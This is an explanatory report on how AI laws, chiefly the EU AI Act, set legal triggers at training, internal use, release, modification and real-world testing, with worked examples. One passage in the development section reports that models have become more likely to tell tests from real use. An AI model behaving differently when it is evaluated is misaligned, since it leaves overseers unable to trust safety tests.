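# How AI regulation separates development, testing and deployment

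## The stages of an AI system's life and why laws separate them

Few of the laws that govern how organisations build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence treat a system the same way throughout its life. A company may have no duties to the authorities while it experiments in its own laboratory, but have to provide a safety assessment before the first sale and another if it later changes the product. The event that starts such a duty is called its legal trigger. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the usual trigger is a system's arrival on the market or its first use. US lawmakers have tried other triggers, including the training of a very large model and extensive use of a model by the developer's own staff.

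The choice matters because a developer can train a powerful model and put it to work inside the company before any customer sees it.

### How developers build and use a large model

Much of the debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Such a model consists mainly of a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, sets out the work in stages, though in practice the stages overlap and developers move back and forth between them.

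Once workers have collected and cleaned the data, pre-training begins. Over weeks or months, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this stage often needs the most computation and data. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular job. Hardly anyone outside the development team comes into contact with it, but people whose writing or pictures are in the data already have privacy and copyright interests at stake.

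Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and reward it for answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. This takes less computation than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. The people exposed to the model are still mostly staff and the workers who rate its answers.

During development, developers test the model, adjust it and test again until the results meet their specification. They also look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. These tests provide only limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

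To make a product, the developer then combines the model with an interface, content filters, web access and other tools. The result is an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, but Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there is no agreed boundary between them.

The developer's own employees are often the first people to rely on the system. This internal deployment can differ considerably from what customers later get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which are built to comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code or launch new training runs. It can affect people outside the company who never use it, for instance if the company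 uses it to analyse its customers' behaviour.

Release makes the model or system available outside the developer, either to selected people (a limited release) or to everyone (a general release). In June 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, released a single underlying model in both ways. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's announcement reported that some customers had also run their own tests on Fable 5 with early access. A developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterward.

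After deployment, developers update the system. They collect feedback, train the model a little more, or connect it to new information, without repeating pre-training. Each update produces a somewhat different system, which reaches people who already depend on the old one.

### Measuring a training run

Lawmakers who want to single out the largest models usually count the arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks.

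The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110, a US presidential order of 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) records that the AI Act's threshold is in force and that the US one has been revoked.

Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone towards the total computation, since later fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and many different companies may do it. A recital of the AI Act favours counting all computation that improves the model before deployment. The case for counting only pre-training has weakened since 2024, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

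### Events that can start a duty

Training compute offers the earliest warning that a system may be dangerous, because developers can estimate it before training begins. The calculation takes little effort, and the companies that rent out chips can verify the result without learning trade secrets. Regulating by compute also confines the burden to a handful of firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that compute is a practical substitute for regulating dangerous abilities directly, because developers often discover those abilities only after training, or even after deployment.

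Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. A small model may be more hazardous than a huge one, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. A developer can also get more ability from a smaller model by letting it work longer on each question. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the thresholds Ansari surveys imposes a duty based on computation during use. Heim and Koessler concede that the measure is crude and recommend it only as a first filter, after which tests of the model would determine the precautions. This use is reasonable as long as the threshold is low enough to include models that gain much of their ability later.

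A law can instead start to apply at the first trial on people outside the laboratory. This suits systems whose risks depend on their surroundings, such as a driverless car or a program that ranks job applicants, and it protects participants before the system is on sale. Such a law does not cover a company's internal tests. It is also a poor fit for general-purpose models, because a developer may release one without running a trial on identifiable participants.

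If internal use triggered legal duties, they would cover the period when staff already rely on a model that outsiders cannot see. People disagree about whether internal use should count, and such a rule would be hard to apply. Internal use generates no customer complaints or press coverage, so a regulator depends on what the company chooses to disclose. It may also have no clear starting date because, as Kwon and Casper describe, a model can pass gradually from experiment to everyday reliance.

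Release has a definite date, and customers, journalists, independent researchers and competitors all notice it. It also usually coincides with a jump in the number of people exposed to the system. But legal duties triggered by release don't cover what happened earlier. If the model's weights can be downloaded, release is also the last point at which a duty can prevent harm, because no later order can recall the copies.

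A duty triggered by changes to a system covers what happens after the first assessment. The law has to specify how large a change must be to trigger the duty, but small changes add up. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March it may have quite different abilities, though no single adjustment was big enough to report.

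Laws can also impose duties when harm occurs. A rule that requires companies to report serious incidents can apply at any stage and picks up failures that nobody predicted. But the regulator learns of these failures only after the damage is done, and learns little about the preceding months of ordinary operation.

Lawmakers also have to decide who owes these duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The law can then use a measure of company size, such as revenue, to determine who is covered, but it must still specify which event triggers each duty.

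### Why release became the usual line

Europe's preference for regulating at release comes from its law on goods. In the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), "placing on the market" means making a product available for the first time on what is now the EU market. Supplying a product in the course of business counts even if it is free. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026, belongs to the same family of laws. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Act took its central terms from that framework, including those for market entry, first use and substantial modification.

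Those terms are modelled on factory production. The European Commission, in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), explains that the rules apply to finished products. A sale agreed before manufacture is complete does not count as placing the product on the market, and neither does handing over pre-production units for testing. Before the finished product reaches the market, the manufacturer must complete the design, the risk assessment, the check against the legal requirements and the paperwork. The Commission calls the moment of placing on the market the "most decisive point in time" for applying the rules.

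Regulating a product when it enters the market makes sense for a kettle, because an unfinished kettle can injure few people outside the factory and a sold one has largely left the manufacturer's control. But the EU found that market entry was not enough on its own, even for goods. Its rules for lifts, machinery and medical devices also apply when a product is "put into service", meaning when the end user first uses it for its intended purpose. If an employer provides a machine for its workers, their first use counts. Some laws also cover equipment that a manufacturer makes for itself. A software update can make an old product legally new. This happens if the update changes what the product does in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, alters or increases the danger, and the product is then supplied or, under some laws, put into service.

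So product law already has ways to deal with a company's use of its own product and later changes to it, but it takes the order of events for granted. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited from it the assumptions that development and deployment happen at separate times, that the risks come from use outside the company, and that duties should therefore begin when a product enters the market. A large AI model can violate all three, because its developer may use it before selling it, use it to help build its successor, and continue training it after the sale.

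### Whether to wait for release

The AI Act's exclusion of research is also deliberate. Recital 25, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, gives the reasons as respect for the freedom of science and support for innovation. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, research and prototyping before release fall outside the law, so in practice the exclusion also covers commercial development.

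Formally assessing every experiment would also take time and money for little public benefit, since many experiments never become products. Kwon and Casper want closer attention to internal use, but accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research. Governments also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": if they act too early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

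One argument for regulating AI systems before release is that some decisions are hard to reverse by then. The clearest example is releasing weights that anyone can download. Another is the choice of training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that emerging research has found that careful data selection can build in strong safeguards. If a legal duty begins only at release, the developer has already chosen the data, and changing it may require an expensive new training run.

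Kwon and Casper also compare AI with other dangerous industries. American drug companies must submit trial plans to the regulator before and during testing, and government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants. The comparison works well for a model that staff already use for consequential work, but less well for pre-training, which involves no patients and, for most of its duration, no finished model to misuse.

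The objections about cost and scientific freedom are far stronger against an early duty to obtain a permit than against an early duty to notify. Telling a regulator that a large training run is under way places little burden on a developer and doesn't restrict the research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes much further and envisages that only developers who submit to oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky models.

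### An invented example: Model M

An imaginary general-purpose model, Model M, makes the laws easier to compare. Its developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million. Training it takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twenty times the EU figure and twice the one in the revoked US order. On 100,000 of the A100 chips described above, that would take nearly eleven weeks at full rated speed and longer in practice, so training could plausibly start in January and staff could be using the model in June.

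| Month | Event | Who gains access | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training starts | The development team | Training compute |
| June | Staff begin using the model in their work | Employees | Internal use |
| August | Selected partners get access | A few outside organisations | Limited release |
| September | The model opens to the public | Anyone | General release |
| November | An update ships | Existing and new users | Change |

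The timeline contains no formal trial on members of the public and no serious incident, so neither of those triggers applies. Under the general law on goods, supplying the partners in August could already count as placing a product on the market, even if they pay nothing, but not if they are only testing a unit still in the manufacturing stage. That difference is fairly easy to see with a kettle, but harder with Model M, which may be the same set of weights in August as in September.

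## The EU AI Act: market entry, first use and the research exemptions

Under the AI Act, a provider's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. Article 5 bans some practices, such as certain uses of subliminal techniques. High-risk systems include those for recruitment, education, policing and border control, and the safety components of products such as medical devices. They must meet detailed requirements, including on data quality and human oversight. Article 50 adds transparency duties for some systems, including those that generate images or text, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Providers of much everyday software, such as spam filters, have almost no obligations.

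The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements, many of which had been due to apply from 2 August that year. The amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

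Articles 111 and 113 of the amended Act now set this timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope, definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems released before August 2026 |
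| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A high-risk system that is already on the market or in use when the requirements for its category take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment product in November 2027 may therefore avoid requirements that apply to a rival launching in January 2028. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

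### What counts as market entry and first use

Four definitions in Article 3 determine when these duties begin. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July amendment did not change them.

"Making available on the market" (Article 3(10)) means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. As in the general law on goods, the supply can be free of charge, and the first supply is called "placing on the market" (Article 3(9)). "Putting into service" (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. The "intended purpose" (Article 3(12)) is the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, public statements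 and technical documentation.

To enter the market, an AI system must be supplied to somebody else, although the recipient need not switch it on. First use can happen without a customer or any commercial activity. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that begins to diagnose patients with an AI system. The hospital has put the system into service even if it built the system itself. But the definition of putting into service covers only systems, and a general-purpose model can only be placed on the market. Lawyers disagree about what this means for a model that its developer uses only in-house.

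A system's intended purpose often determines whether it is high-risk. The provider of a document-sorting program has few duties under the Act until it advertises the program for ranking job applicants. Sales materials and manuals both help define the intended purpose, so a provider can't easily rule out a use in the small print while promoting it on a website. A customer who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use can become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

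The Act also covers developers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output.

In 2026, lawmakers used the same events to define a new ban on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not place such a system on the market or put it into service, and a deployer may not use one for that purpose. But the preamble to the amending regulation states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images.

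### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity before a system or model enters the market or goes into service. Meszaros and colleagues call these the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption.

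The development-phase exemption is broad but temporary. A company can rely on it while building a product that it intends to sell, but it ends at the first sale or first use. It does not cover real-world testing, for which the Act has separate conditions. The scientific-use exemption is much narrower, but it can last for the system's whole life. A university that builds a system to analyse images of tumours, and uses it in the laboratory without diagnosing anyone, can rely on this exemption for years. It needs the exemption because a finished system in daily use has already gone into service, so the development-phase exemption no longer applies.

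Recital 25 in the Act's preamble explains why lawmakers wanted both exemptions. Out of respect for scientific freedom, they excluded systems that exist only for science. They dealt separately with "product-oriented" research, which they also did not want the Act to undermine. Once a product enters the market or goes into service, the provider must comply with the Act, even if the product came out of exempt research. Other systems remain subject to the Act even if researchers can use them in their work, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt because a chemist uses it to plan experiments. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not bind courts.

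### A CV-screening tool, from laboratory to licence

Suppose that computer scientists at a public university in the EU build a program that ranks job applications, in order to study whether such programs treat older applicants unfairly. The example is set in 2028, after the high-risk requirements for recruitment systems have started to apply.

Article 2(8) exempts the team's work from the Act while they collect old applications, train the program and test it in the laboratory. It would do so even if the university already hoped to sell the result. When the program is finished and the team uses it for experiments, the university has arguably put it into service, but Article 2(6) exempts it because it is used solely for science. Article 2(8) would not exempt trying the program out on people who are applying for real jobs, because that is real-world testing.

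The team then publishes its work. A paper describing the results is not an AI system, so the Act doesn't apply to its publication. But major machine-learning conferences also encourage researchers to release their code and models, and scholars disagree about whether the Act applies when they do. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that uploading a system to a public website can amount to placing it on the market, and that the scientific-use exemption doesn't cover this. Meszaros and colleagues treat a system as exempt if its developer places it on the market solely for research. The wording supports Wernick and Meding on this point, since Article 2(6) mentions only first use, while Article 2(8) also mentions market entry.

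Even so, an upload is market entry only if it forms part of a commercial activity. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, that depends on the circumstances of each case, such as how regularly someone supplies the product and with what intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding would extend "commercial" to professional activity in general. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as product safety, and that a narrow reading would exempt public bodies from rules plainly meant for them. That worry seems overstated, because a public body that uses its own system puts it into service, which the Act defines without any commercial element. A single free release by academics is therefore probably not market entry, although Wernick and Meding note that there is no case law on this.

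The form of the release also matters, because the high-risk requirements apply to systems. Uploading only the weights may not trigger them, whereas a demonstration website probably turns the model into a system. The university could also state in the documentation that the program is only for research. Wernick and Meding suggest such a label, but concede that it would not work where the risks are obvious. An open-source licence would not help, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones. On balance, releasing the weights with a research-only label is fairly safe, unlike running a website that invites employers to submit CVs.

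Next, the university's personnel office starts using the program to shortlist candidates. The Act now clearly applies, because the university has put the system into service for its own use. Article 2(6) does not exempt the system, despite its research-only label, because the university has given it a purpose that is no longer solely scientific. The university is the provider, since it developed the system and put it into service under its own name, and also the deployer, since it uses the system. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the university must complete the conformity assessment and the technical documentation before it draws up the first shortlist.

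This answer could have been different if the personnel office had started using the system in 2026, before the high-risk requirements applied. The university could then have kept using it without meeting those requirements until it changed the design significantly, or until August 2030 if the system counts as one intended for public authorities.

Finally, the university licenses the program to a firm. This is a commercial supply, so the university places the program on the market, unless its earlier upload already did so. The Act applies either way, and the university remains the provider. The firm becomes a deployer when it uses the program to hire people. If the firm instead sells the program under its own name, it becomes the provider. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that under the amended Act the original provider must then cooperate, hand over technical documentation,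 disclose known limitations and give the access needed for testing.

None of this makes the earlier laboratory work unlawful. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a project loses its exemption retroactively if it turns out to be commercially valuable. Recital 25 suggests it doesn't, because the obligation to comply starts when the research results in a product.

### Disputes about the exemptions

The "sole purpose" requirement is hard to apply when plans change. Meszaros and colleagues describe a system first meant for detecting melanoma in patients, whose developers decide midway through development to use it only for research and never use it for anything else. It poses no more risk to patients than a system designed for research from the start, but it may not qualify for the exemption because its development did not have a solely scientific purpose throughout. Meszaros and colleagues also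 conclude that a company's diagnostic system is not exempt if a university buys it and uses it only for research. Intentions are also hard to prove, particularly years later.

The word "scientific" is also unclear, because EU law has no common definition of scientific research, although its data protection and copyright laws also contain special rules for it. Many projects involve both universities and companies, and some public funders require a commercial partner even for research with no foreseeable application. Wernick and Meding read the scientific-use exemption as covering only research inside an institution or by a direct collaborator. Some work at commercial laboratories resembles academic science, which raises the question of whether it counts as scientific too.

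Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, criticize the exemptions for relying on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research. This is only partly fair, because Article 2(8) explicitly protects commercial development and Article 2(6) applies according to the system's purpose, regardless of who owns the laboratory. But a joint project can have two purposes. A university may want to publish while its partner wants a product, and the Act gives no rule for deciding which purpose counts.

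Other critics fear that companies will abuse the exemptions. In a paper on the draft Act, the legal scholar Liane Colonna asked whether the research exemption was a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", meaning the use of gaps in the law to avoid stricter rules, according to Aalborg University's seminar announcement *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023). Meszaros and colleagues have since suggested ways a company might do this. It could split a diagnostic product into several systems and declare only one of them for testing on patients, keeping the others nominally in the laboratory. Or a Belgian company could train a system at home and have a contractor test it on patients in India. They think such schemes would probably fail because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU. This reasoning is less convincing for the trial in India, because the patients are outside the EU and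 nobody in the EU would have to use the results.

A company gains little from calling a project "scientific" before release, since Article 2(8) already exempts its development work. It gains more from the label once the system is in use. For example, a hospital might describe a system as research while doctors quietly follow its recommendations. This would be illegal, but the authorities might not find out, because the hospital does not have to register an exempt project or tell a regulator that it is relying on Article 2(6). Meszaros and colleagues propose transparency requirements for research projects with private partners, which would address this weakness without subjecting every experiment to the Act.

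Wernick and Meding are more worried about honest researchers. A university that accidentally becomes the provider of a high-risk system faces the same requirements as a large company, usually without the staff or money to meet them. They don't expect regulators to make research organisations a priority, but they expect cautious university lawyers to advise against releasing models, which would make it harder for other scientists to check published results. Wernick and Meding want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation, and to give research institutions the concessions that small companies receive.

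Supporters of broad exemptions can point to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific freedom. Narrower exemptions would require officials to decide which experiments are scientific enough, often before the researchers know what they will find. If exempt research causes harm, supporters can point to other laws. Article 2(8) requires exempt work to comply with the rest of EU law, and Article 2(7) preserves the rules on personal data and privacy. Under Recital 25, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

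How much protection other laws give depends on the research. In the CV example, data protection law governs the team's use of old applications from the first day. But that law also makes allowances for science. *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services* explains that researchers may reuse personal data without consent in some circumstances and may refuse a request to erase it. Data protection law also offers little protection against dangers unrelated to personal data, such as a model that could help someone design a pathogen. The argument that other laws fill the gap is therefore much stronger for recruitment tools than for the most capable general-purpose models.

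Wernick and Meding report that the Commission's late 2025 proposal to amend the Act recognised the need for guidelines on both research exemptions, mainly because of research in medical AI. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, also lists the exemptions among the subjects stakeholders asked to have clarified as the Commission planned its guidance for 2026. The amendment that lawmakers adopted in July left the text of both exemptions unchanged.

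### Requirements that reach back into development

The exemption for development gives providers of high-risk systems only limited relief. They must meet the requirements by the time the system enters the market or goes into service, and most of these require work during development. According to Wernick and Meding, a provider has to plan a risk management system in advance and maintain it throughout the AI system's life. It must document its design choices and how it chose and handled its data, including how it addressed bias. It must also make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack.

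For the CV tool, the university would have to show where the old applications came from and whether some groups were missing from them. It would also have to design the program so that a recruiter could understand a ranking and overrule it. If the research team kept no records, the university might need to assemble new data and retrain the program before the personnel office could use it. Bizzaro and Napolitano consider it practically impossible to trace a trained model's compliance back to its origin. This is too pessimistic for a small program whose developers kept good notes, but plausible for one that builds on another company's model. To help in such cases, the amended Act requires written agreements under which suppliers give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. Some open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not.

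During development, no authority can fine the university under the Act for a poor dataset. The defect becomes a breach only when the university releases the program or puts it to use. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can then reach €15 million, or more for very large companies. Researchers can therefore try out bad ideas and discard them, but a regulator may not learn of a faulty dataset until it is expensive to replace.

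The 2026 amendment shows that lawmakers expect providers to prepare for the high-risk requirements before they apply. A developer may need sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, to find out whether a system discriminates, but data protection law normally restricts the use of such information. The Act now permits providers to use it to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The preamble to the amending regulation explains that this permission applies before the high-risk requirements do so that providers can prepare.

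A company that intends to sell a recruitment system can plan for all this from the beginning, but scientists with no product in mind have little reason to. The burden therefore falls most heavily on research that unexpectedly proves useful.

### China's line at service to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A firm that built a generative system to assess its own job applicants would therefore trigger the EU's rules at first use but not the Chinese measures. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must carry out a security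 assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also affect development indirectly, because providers must use training data from lawful sources. China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, also focus on online services. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for AI ethics rules and closer monitoring of risks, but it does not attach legal duties to the start of training or internal use.

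## Testing on the public before release: EU trials and California's driverless cars

Many developers cannot find out whether a product works until they try it on the people it is for. A program that ranks emergency patients by urgency may do well on old hospital records and badly in a crowded waiting room. Trials on the public are the hardest stage for lawmakers to classify. They resemble research because the product is unfinished and its developer is still learning from it, but a bad ranking can delay a real patient's treatment just as much in a trial as after release.

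If lawmakers treated the trial as research, the AI Act would not protect the patients. If they treated it as market entry, the provider would have to prove that the system met the Act's requirements before running the trial, even though the trial might provide the evidence needed to do so.

The Act therefore creates an intermediate category. The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, so the Act applies to it. But under Article 3(57), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* reproduces, such testing does not count as market entry or first use if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. The definition covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data and check whether the system complies with the Act. A provider that fails to meet any of the conditions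 loses this protection and may have put a high-risk system into service without a conformity assessment.

Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems. It does not cover a company that gives selected partners early access to a general chatbot, and it does not permit anyone to test a banned practice. It also does not cover the tests that government experts run on frontier models, which involve no members of the public.

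### The conditions for a trial

The provider must first write a real-world testing plan that describes the trial's aims and methods, where and for how long it will run, which people it will involve and how the provider will monitor it. The provider submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the trial will take place. The authority must approve both the plan and the trial. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, both count as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, provided national law allows approval by silence.

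This rule stops a slow authority from blocking a trial indefinitely, but it also lets a trial begin even if no official has read the plan. That could easily happen, since some member states were slow to set up their supervisory bodies.

Most providers must also register the trial in an EU database. Springlex's *Annex IX* (2024) lists what the entry must include, such as an identification number, the names of the provider and any deployers, and a description of the system and its intended purpose. Trials for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section of the database, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Other entries are also open only to the authorities unless the provider agrees to publish them.

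A trial may last no longer than its purpose requires, and six months at most. The provider can extend it by another six months without a new approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in the EU.

Participants must give informed consent beforehand. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them clearly what the trial is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. The provider must also tell them that they can refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's decision about them to be reversed or ignored. The provider keeps a dated record of the consent and gives each person a copy. Those who leave can have their personal data deleted, but leaving does not undo what was already done in the trial.

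Only law enforcement is exempt from asking for consent, and the European Commission's *Recital 141* limits the exemption to cases where asking would prevent the test. For example, police might be unable to test a system that looks for suspicious behaviour if people knew about the test, because they would behave differently. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete their personal data afterwards. These people may never learn that they took part, so they are unlikely to be able to complain if the police break the rules, and their protection depends almost entirely on the authority's inspections.

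Article 60 also requires that users can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This requirement suits a trial in which the system recommends rejecting a loan, because a bank employee can reconsider the application, but it works much less well for decisions that take effect within seconds.

If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If the provider can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the trial until it can, or end the trial. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must have a procedure for recalling the system quickly and remains liable for any damage. The authority can demand information and inspect the trial without warning, remotely or on site.

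### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider can also run a trial inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development of a new system for a limited time. *Chapter VI*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules as they stood before the July amendment, describes the authority's role as guidance, supervision and support.

A sandbox can start much earlier than an Article 60 trial. It may cover training and laboratory tests as well as work with the public, and it is open to innovative systems even if they are not high-risk. The provider and the authority must agree on a plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The authority supervises the provider more closely than in a trial, but also advises it on what the law requires. If the provider follows the plan and the advice in good faith, Article 57 protects it from fines under the Act, though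 it must still pay for any damage it causes.

Article 59 also allows providers of certain systems that serve an important public interest, such as detecting disease, to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The data must stay in a protected environment, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. A company could therefore use old patient records to train a triage tool in a sandbox, but it could not rely on Article 59 to rank the same patients for treatment.

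A company that knows what the law requires and only needs evidence from real users will probably find Article 60 simpler. A sandbox is more useful to a company that is unsure whether its product is high-risk or how to meet the requirements.

### What changed in July 2026

Before the amendment, Article 60 covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and education. It now also covers AI in some regulated products, including toys and lifts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* gives the old and new wording together.

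A new Article 60a covers products that have their own approval systems, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Member states can choose whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products, and must notify the Commission of their rules before using them. The provider and the responsible authority must agree on a testing plan. Most of the protections in Article 60 carry over, including consent, time limits and incident reporting, but the requirement for reversible outcomes does not, presumably because the harm caused by a car failing to brake can't be reversed.

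Consent is also of limited use on a public road. The Act requires it from the "subjects" of a test, whom it defines as people who participate. This plainly includes a passenger, but probably not a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car.

The testing and sandbox provisions started to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. Each member state originally had until the same date to have at least one national sandbox running. The amending regulation from the European Parliament and Council moved this deadline to 2 August 2027, and states may still meet it by sharing a sandbox. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may now also set up an EU-level sandbox for systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms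 and search engines. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority.

There appears to be no reliable public total of the sandboxes or trials under the Act. Outsiders cannot easily count the trials because they cannot see most of the register.

### A hospital tries a triage tool

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a hospital agrees to try it from September to December 2028. Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and all the high-risk requirements will apply by then.

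The company should submit its plan by the end of July to give the authority its 30 days. It then registers the trial and signs an agreement with the hospital on who is responsible for what. It must also give the hospital instructions for using the tool. An ethics committee must review the trial if national law requires it, and the rules on clinical studies may also apply if the tool counts as a medical device. Both organisations need qualified staff to oversee the trial, with enough time and authority to intervene.

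Consent is the hardest condition to meet. Some emergency patients are unconscious, confused or in severe pain, and Article 60 has no exception for medical emergencies. The hospital could ask a patient's legal representative where there is one, but it would probably have to leave out many of the sickest people. The trial would then produce less evidence about these patients than about others, even though mistakes matter most for them.

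During the trial, a nurse should assess each participant independently and be free to overrule the tool. Checking the ranking an hour later would not be enough, since the delay may already have harmed the patient. If the tool gives a stroke patient a low priority and the delay causes serious harm, the company has to report the incident and either fix the problem immediately or stop the trial. Other participants can leave at any time and return to ordinary triage.

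When the trial ends, the company notifies the authority and reports the final results. The hospital then has to switch the tool off, even if staff have come to depend on it. Continued use would count as putting the tool into service, so the company must complete the conformity assessment before the hospital can use it again. The company can use evidence from the trial in that assessment.

In early 2027, Article 60 will apply but the high-risk requirements will not. Under the AI Act, a hospital starting then would need a plan, an approval and every participant's consent to run a trial, but could put the tool straight into service without a conformity assessment. Medical-device law may prevent this in practice. Until December 2027, however, providers of such tools have little reason under the Act itself to run a trial first.

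### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates driverless cars by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment.

In California, autonomous cars already drive on public roads during testing, before deployment. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as letting members of the public operate the cars, or using them for sale, lease, or paid transport of people or goods. Members of the public may ride in a test car only if they pay no fee and the manufacturer receives no compensation. Payment therefore matters much more than in the EU, where supplying a product free of charge can still count as market entry.

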